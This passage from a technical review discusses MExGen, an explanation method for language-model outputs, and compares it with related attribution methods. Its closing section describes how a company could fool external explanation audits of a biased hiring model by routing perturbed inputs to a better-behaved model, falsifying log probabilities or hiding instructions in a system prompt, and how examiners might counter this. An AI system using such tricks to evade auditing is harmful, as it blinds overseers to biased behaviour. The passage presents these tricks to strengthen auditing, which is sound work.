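The test is still sensible for someone who wants to know which parts of an article would change the summary if they were removed. It isn't entirely circular, since MExGen computes its scores from small deletions and the test checks those scores against larger deletions. The results are weaker evidence that MExGen identifies what the model relied on in some broader sense.

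### The user study

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also ran a user study, which measures people's judgments of explanations rather than the effect of deleting text. They recruited 96 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company and used the answers of 88. Participants saw articles from a set of ten XSUM examples, along with DistilBART's summaries and shading that showed the scores. For each pair of explanations, they chose which better explained how the model had produced the summary and which they preferred.

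BERT seemed more faithful to 57% of participants and Log Prob to 35%, while 64% preferred BERT and 31% preferred Log Prob. The rest on each question considered the two identical. Monteiro Paes and colleagues infer that having access to only a model's text output may sometimes involve no loss.

Among the algorithms, C-LIME seemed significantly more faithful than L-SHAP (p = 0.011). The team made three comparisons, so it required a p-value below about 0.017. PartitionSHAP's advantage over L-SHAP did not meet that threshold (p = 0.046), and C-LIME and PartitionSHAP did not differ significantly (p = 0.57). The preference for the multi-level display that gives MExGen its name over shading by whole sentences was also not significant (56% to 44%).

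Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that the user study agrees with the automated tests, but the agreement is limited. For this model and dataset, L-SHAP had the highest AUPC and PartitionSHAP by far the lowest, yet L-SHAP did worst with the participants. Log Prob had also scored higher than BERT in the automated tests.

The mismatch could be partly because participants saw the article, the summary and the shading, but not how the model behaved when text was missing. They could only judge whether the shaded text looked like a likely source. The team acknowledges that perceived faithfulness may differ from actual faithfulness, but argues that the participants' experience with language models improves their judgements. The same caution applies to a later user study by Boyle (2025), in *CafGa*, in which participants found explanations with customizable units more useful than those from MExGen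 or PartitionSHAP.

A faithful explanation can look wrong because models don't always use a text as people would. Ju and colleagues trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about a document, then removed the questions. The model still chose the same answer 64% of the time. For many of those answers, a faithful explanation would give the question little weight, and most readers would probably think that was a mistake.

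## How MExGen compares with other methods

ICX360, the IBM toolkit that contains MExGen, has two other explanation methods, CELL and Token Highlighter. Wei and colleagues classify such methods by how much access to the model they require, how large their input units are, and how much of the output they explain at once. All three explain a phrase or sentence of output as a whole, but they differ in model access, input unit size, and what they give the user.

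| Method | Access to the model | Input units | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MExGen | Text only, or probabilities | Large units first, then smaller ones | A score for each unit |
| CELL | Text only | Words or phrases | An edited prompt |
| Token Highlighter | Gradients | Tokens, which users can combine into larger units | A score for each token or larger unit |

CELL (Contrastive Explanations for Large Language Models) looks for a small edit to the prompt that changes the response in a way the user has chosen, such as making it contradict the original response or making it less preferable. In the toolkit's demonstration, a model answered "Airline" when asked for the best way to get from New York to Los Angeles. CELL changed "way" to "price", and the model answered "$1,099". The search used 10 of the 50 model calls allowed. This shows that one edit is enough to alter the response, but it doesn't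 rank the rest of the prompt as MExGen does. CELL has a language model write the replacement words, so the edited prompt can stay grammatical.

Token Highlighter helps users inspect prompts that may be attempts to get around a model's safeguards. It scores each input token by using gradients to measure how strongly the likelihood of a given response depends on that token.

Users can run all three methods on models from the Hugging Face library. MExGen and CELL also work with models hosted on a server through a program called vLLM. The toolkit includes the C-LIME and L-SHAP versions of MExGen and a tool for plotting perturbation curves. Wei and colleagues provide an introductory notebook for each method that people can try in a browser.

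Wei and colleagues also name features that ICX360 lacks, including attention-based methods, more efficient black-box methods, and explanations that treat a model's written reasoning as part of the context. Other researchers have worked on all three.

### Other adaptations of LIME and SHAP

Captum, TextGenSHAP and ContextCite also adapt LIME or SHAP to generated text, but they require the model's probabilities, so they don't work when the model returns only text.

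Captum is a library for explaining PyTorch models. Its version of LIME computes the log probability of the whole output, much as MExGen's Log Prob does, and lets users define the units by hand. (A feature table in the ICX360 paper lists Captum as unable to explain a full output, but the paper's text describes it doing so.) Captum differs mainly in using standard LIME, which did worse than C-LIME in the one available comparison, and in not dividing important units further. Monteiro Paes and colleagues left Captum's versions of SHAP out of their tests because they were slow and PartitionSHAP seemed to make them unnecessary.

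TextGenSHAP estimates Shapley values faster by using speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. This speeds up each calculation, while MExGen saves time by scoring fewer units with fewer perturbations. The two approaches might be compatible, but the MExGen team didn't test TextGenSHAP.

ContextCite is the closest of the three to C-LIME. It removes random sets of sentences, records the probability of the original response each time, and fits a linear model whose weights are the scores. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) ran this procedure with 32 to 256 perturbations per explanation. The number of perturbations C-LIME uses depends on the length of the text. At ten per unit, an article of 40 sentences takes 400 before MExGen splits any sentence into smaller units. ContextCite can use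 fewer because its linear model is sparse, so many sentences get a weight of zero. That works well if only a few sentences matter, whereas C-LIME scores every unit.

ContextCite also uses one preset unit size, such as sentences. Monteiro Paes and colleagues argue that working at several levels gives better explanations, and Wei and colleagues add that it saves computation. Neither paper tests these claims against ContextCite. Working at several levels does save a lot of computation for someone who wants scores for words or phrases, but it doesn't help someone who only wants to know which sentences mattered.

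The closest evidence to the missing comparison comes from Trinh and colleagues, who tested ContextCite against AttriBoT, a fast approximation of LOO. MExGen uses LOO to choose which sentences to divide when it explains larger models. On CNN/DM articles, they removed the unit that each method ranked highest and measured the fall in the log probability of the response. For Llama 3 8B, the falls were almost equal, at 52.8 for ContextCite and 52.5 for AttriBoT. For Qwen 3 8B, the fall was 51.9 for ContextCite and twice as large, 104.9, for AttriBoT. But ContextCite better predicted the effect of removing random sets of units, with a rank correlation of 0.94 for both models, compared with 0.85 and 0.87 for AttriBoT. Trinh and colleagues point out that each measure tends to favour the method that resembles it.

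### Making explanations cheaper

In a separate project, *Selective Explanations* (2024), Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon also worked on reducing the computation that explanations require. They start from amortized explainers, which are models trained to predict attribution scores in a single step. These quick explanations are sometimes wrong. For a restaurant review that a model had classified as negative, the quick explanation missed the phrase "not amazing", which a slower, more thorough method had picked out. Their system estimates how unreliable each quick explanation is, for instance by training several explainers and measuring how much they disagree. It keeps the explanations that seem reliable and blends the others with scores from a sampling method, which reduced the mean squared error for the restaurant review from 0.31 to 0.07. The system explains a model's choice among classes, so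 it would need adapting for generated text.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues apply a similar idea to generated text with AT2 (Attribution with Attention). A language model has many attention heads, components that each assign their own weights to the earlier tokens. Some heads are much more informative than others. When Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about the shortest field goal in a football game, one head put high weights on the three distances in the answer, 27, 21 and 25 yards, while two others concentrated on seemingly unrelated text. AT2 learns how far to rely on each head:

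score(s) = Σ θ(l, h) × a(l, h, s)

Here s is a part of the input, and a(l, h, s) is the attention from head h in layer l to s, averaged over the output tokens. The sum runs over all heads in all layers. The coefficients θ are fitted so that the scores predict the effects of deletions, using 2,000 training examples with 32 random deletions each.

Training AT2 takes about as much computation as 64,000 runs of the model, or 2,000 explanations at 32 perturbations each. After that, an explanation takes less than half the time of one run. AT2 performed about as well as ContextCite's procedure with a substantial number of perturbations, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where a plain average of the attention heads did poorly. It did about as well when trained on general instructions as when trained on the task itself. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used its scores to delete unimportant passages before a model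 answered questions from HotpotQA, and the answers improved. AT2 is probably a better choice than MExGen for someone who runs an open model and needs thousands of explanations. But it requires access to the attention weights and has to be trained again for every new model.

Picov and Goru (2026) designed RoPE-LIME for closed models. They criticize methods that have the closed model write a new output for every perturbation, calling this costly, and also noisy because a small change to the input can lead to very different wording. The criticism applies to MExGen with text-only access. Monteiro Paes and colleagues had the models always choose the most likely token, which removes deliberate randomness, but a deletion can still change the wording without changing the meaning. Scalarizers such as BERT are meant to tolerate such changes but do so imperfectly.

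RoPE-LIME calls the closed model once, to get the output. A small open model then computes how probable that output would be given each perturbed input. MExGen's BART scalarizer uses a second model in a similar way, but gives it the closed model's new output for each perturbed input instead of the input itself. Because RoPE-LIME never runs the closed model on the perturbed inputs, its scores show how the small model would use the context. They explain the closed model only if both models use the context in the same way.

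The published tests don't settle whether they do. Picov and Goru labelled the five most influential words in each of 50 general-knowledge questions and checked whether RoPE-LIME found them. With Qwen-8B as the small model, it scored 0.51 on the F1 measure, where 1 is perfect agreement. gSMILE, a method that regenerates text with GPT-4o-mini, scored 0.37. On HotpotQA, RoPE-LIME also found the relevant sentences more often than a version that removed one sentence at a time. It scored 0.46 against 0.27 for questions with 9 to 11 sentences, although the researchers had used the same questions to pick the best of several settings for each length. Neither test included MExGen, and both used what people considered relevant as the standard, which may differ from what the closed model used.

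### Influence through the model's own text

Many models write out intermediate steps before answering, and the answer may depend on the prompt only through those steps. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) argue that many attribution methods miss this indirect influence. Their method, CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations), first uses an existing method to score how each generated sentence depends on the prompt and on the sentences generated before it. It then sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest so that each generated sentence's scores add up to 1.

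Suppose that a model derives a step from two prompt sentences, with 70% of the influence coming from the first and 30% from the second. The answer then gets 60% of its influence from the step and 40% directly from the second sentence. Counting only direct influence, the first sentence scores zero. CAGE passes the step's share back to the prompt, so the first sentence scores 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 and the second scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58. For longer chains, the calculation is

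T = D(I − D)⁻¹

where D is the table of direct shares, I is the identity matrix, and T is the table of total influence.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on maths problems padded with irrelevant sentences. They measured the proportion of relevant sentences that got between half and one and a half times an equal share of the credit. With simple deletion as the underlying method, CAGE raised this proportion from 0.26 to 0.44 for Llama 3 8B. The average improvement over all models and methods was 40%, which the paper's abstract presents as a gain in faithfulness. In the deletion tests, which measure faithfulness more directly, CAGE did better in every comparison, but the average gains were smaller, at 16% on the maths problems and 11% on two other datasets. Because CAGE sets negative scores to zero, it can't show which sentences made an answer less likely.

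The paper doesn't compare CAGE with MExGen, which is probably less affected by this problem. With text-only access, the model generates a new response for every perturbation, so a missing fact can change a step and then the answer. With Log Prob, a missing fact makes the original step less probable, which affects the score if the step is part of the target output. The problem would arise if a user explained only the final answer and left the steps in the input, because the model could then get the missing fact from its own earlier text.

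### Tests by other researchers

Boyle and colleagues compared MExGen with explanations that people had helped to make using CafGa, a tool that lets users group words into units by hand. In one example, GPT-4o-mini advised against a restaurant because it served only steak tartare and the customer disliked raw meat. Fidelity on CafGa's own measure rose from 0.77 with scores for whole sentences to 0.96 when the user separated out the key phrases.

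Ten people first made explanations with CafGa. Four experts then compared ten sets of three explanations, one each from CafGa, MExGen and PartitionSHAP, and chose the most helpful in each set. On average across five kinds of task, they chose CafGa's explanation 64% of the time, MExGen's 28% and PartitionSHAP's 8%. These figures are rough because there were only four judges. CafGa's lead also reflects the work people put into choosing the units, which would be hard to repeat for thousands of documents. MExGen's lead over PartitionSHAP, the other automatic method, is clearer here than in MExGen's own user study, where C-LIME and PartitionSHAP didn't differ significantly.

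Monteiro Paes and colleagues mention one other outside use of MExGen. In 2024, Christos Fragkathoulas and Odysseas Spyridon Chlapanis used a modified version to find the words a model needed to answer questions. They found that this version was more faithful than asking the model for its own keywords.

Trinh and colleagues did not test MExGen, but their results on what happens when a model already knows the answer probably apply to it. They trained three models further on a collection of cybersecurity documents, then gave each model 1,987 multiple-choice questions with six passages of context, three from the training documents and three from documents the models had not seen in this training. Rankings from before and after training disagreed for the two Qwen 3 models as well as for Llama 3 8B, with agreement between 0.34 and 0.56 for the Qwen 3 models. Some of the disagreement may be due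 to effects of the training other than learning these facts.

The researchers also tried to use the scores to tell which passages contained knowledge the model had already learned. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. None of the methods was designed for this, so the researchers had to invent rules for turning scores into labels, and better rules might improve the results somewhat. Deletion tests like the one behind MExGen's AUPC results don't reveal when a method underrates a familiar passage, because deleting the passage also has little effect in the test.

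To get around this, Trinh and colleagues also judged rankings by whether the model answered correctly. For Qwen 3 32B, the three passages that a method called TracLLM ranked highest alone provided the full benefit of the context. Removing those three reduced the benefit by only 44%, presumably because the other passages contained some of the same information, a redundancy that LOO handles badly.

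### Who should compute the explanation

Monteiro Paes and colleagues warn that someone could manipulate a post hoc explanation to hide a model's bad behaviour. Suppose a company's model writes assessments of job applications and is harsher on people with foreign names. If the company computed the explanations itself, it could use only perturbations that leave the name in place, so the name would never get a score.

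Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest having a different party compute the explanations and, where possible, combining them with other types of explanation. MExGen suits this arrangement because this examiner only has to send inputs and read the outputs. The examiner would choose the perturbations and should be allowed many queries. Each explanation covers a single output, so finding patterns also requires many queries. For example, explaining 200 applications at 100 queries each would take 20,000.

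This would stop the company from keeping the name out of the test. If the examiner also chose the applications, units and scalarizer, the company couldn't pick the settings that made its model look best. Changing the scalarizer, for example, can change which sentence ranks highest.

But Monteiro Paes and colleagues say only that their proposal avoids "one path to obfuscation". The company would still control the model that answers. MExGen's deletions often leave broken sentences, which the company could detect and send to a better-behaved model. It could falsify the log probabilities, although this wouldn't affect an examiner who used only the text. It could also put the harmful instruction in a hidden system prompt, which the examiner can't remove and therefore can't score.

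With enough queries, the examiner could make some of these tricks harder to carry out. Swapping one name for another leaves the sentences intact, and the examiner could mix such edits with ordinary requests and send them all through ordinary customer accounts. Methods that need fewer queries would be less useful here. AT2 would require the company to share the model's attention weights, and RoPE-LIME would query the company's model only once, so nearly all its measurements would come from the examiner's own small model.
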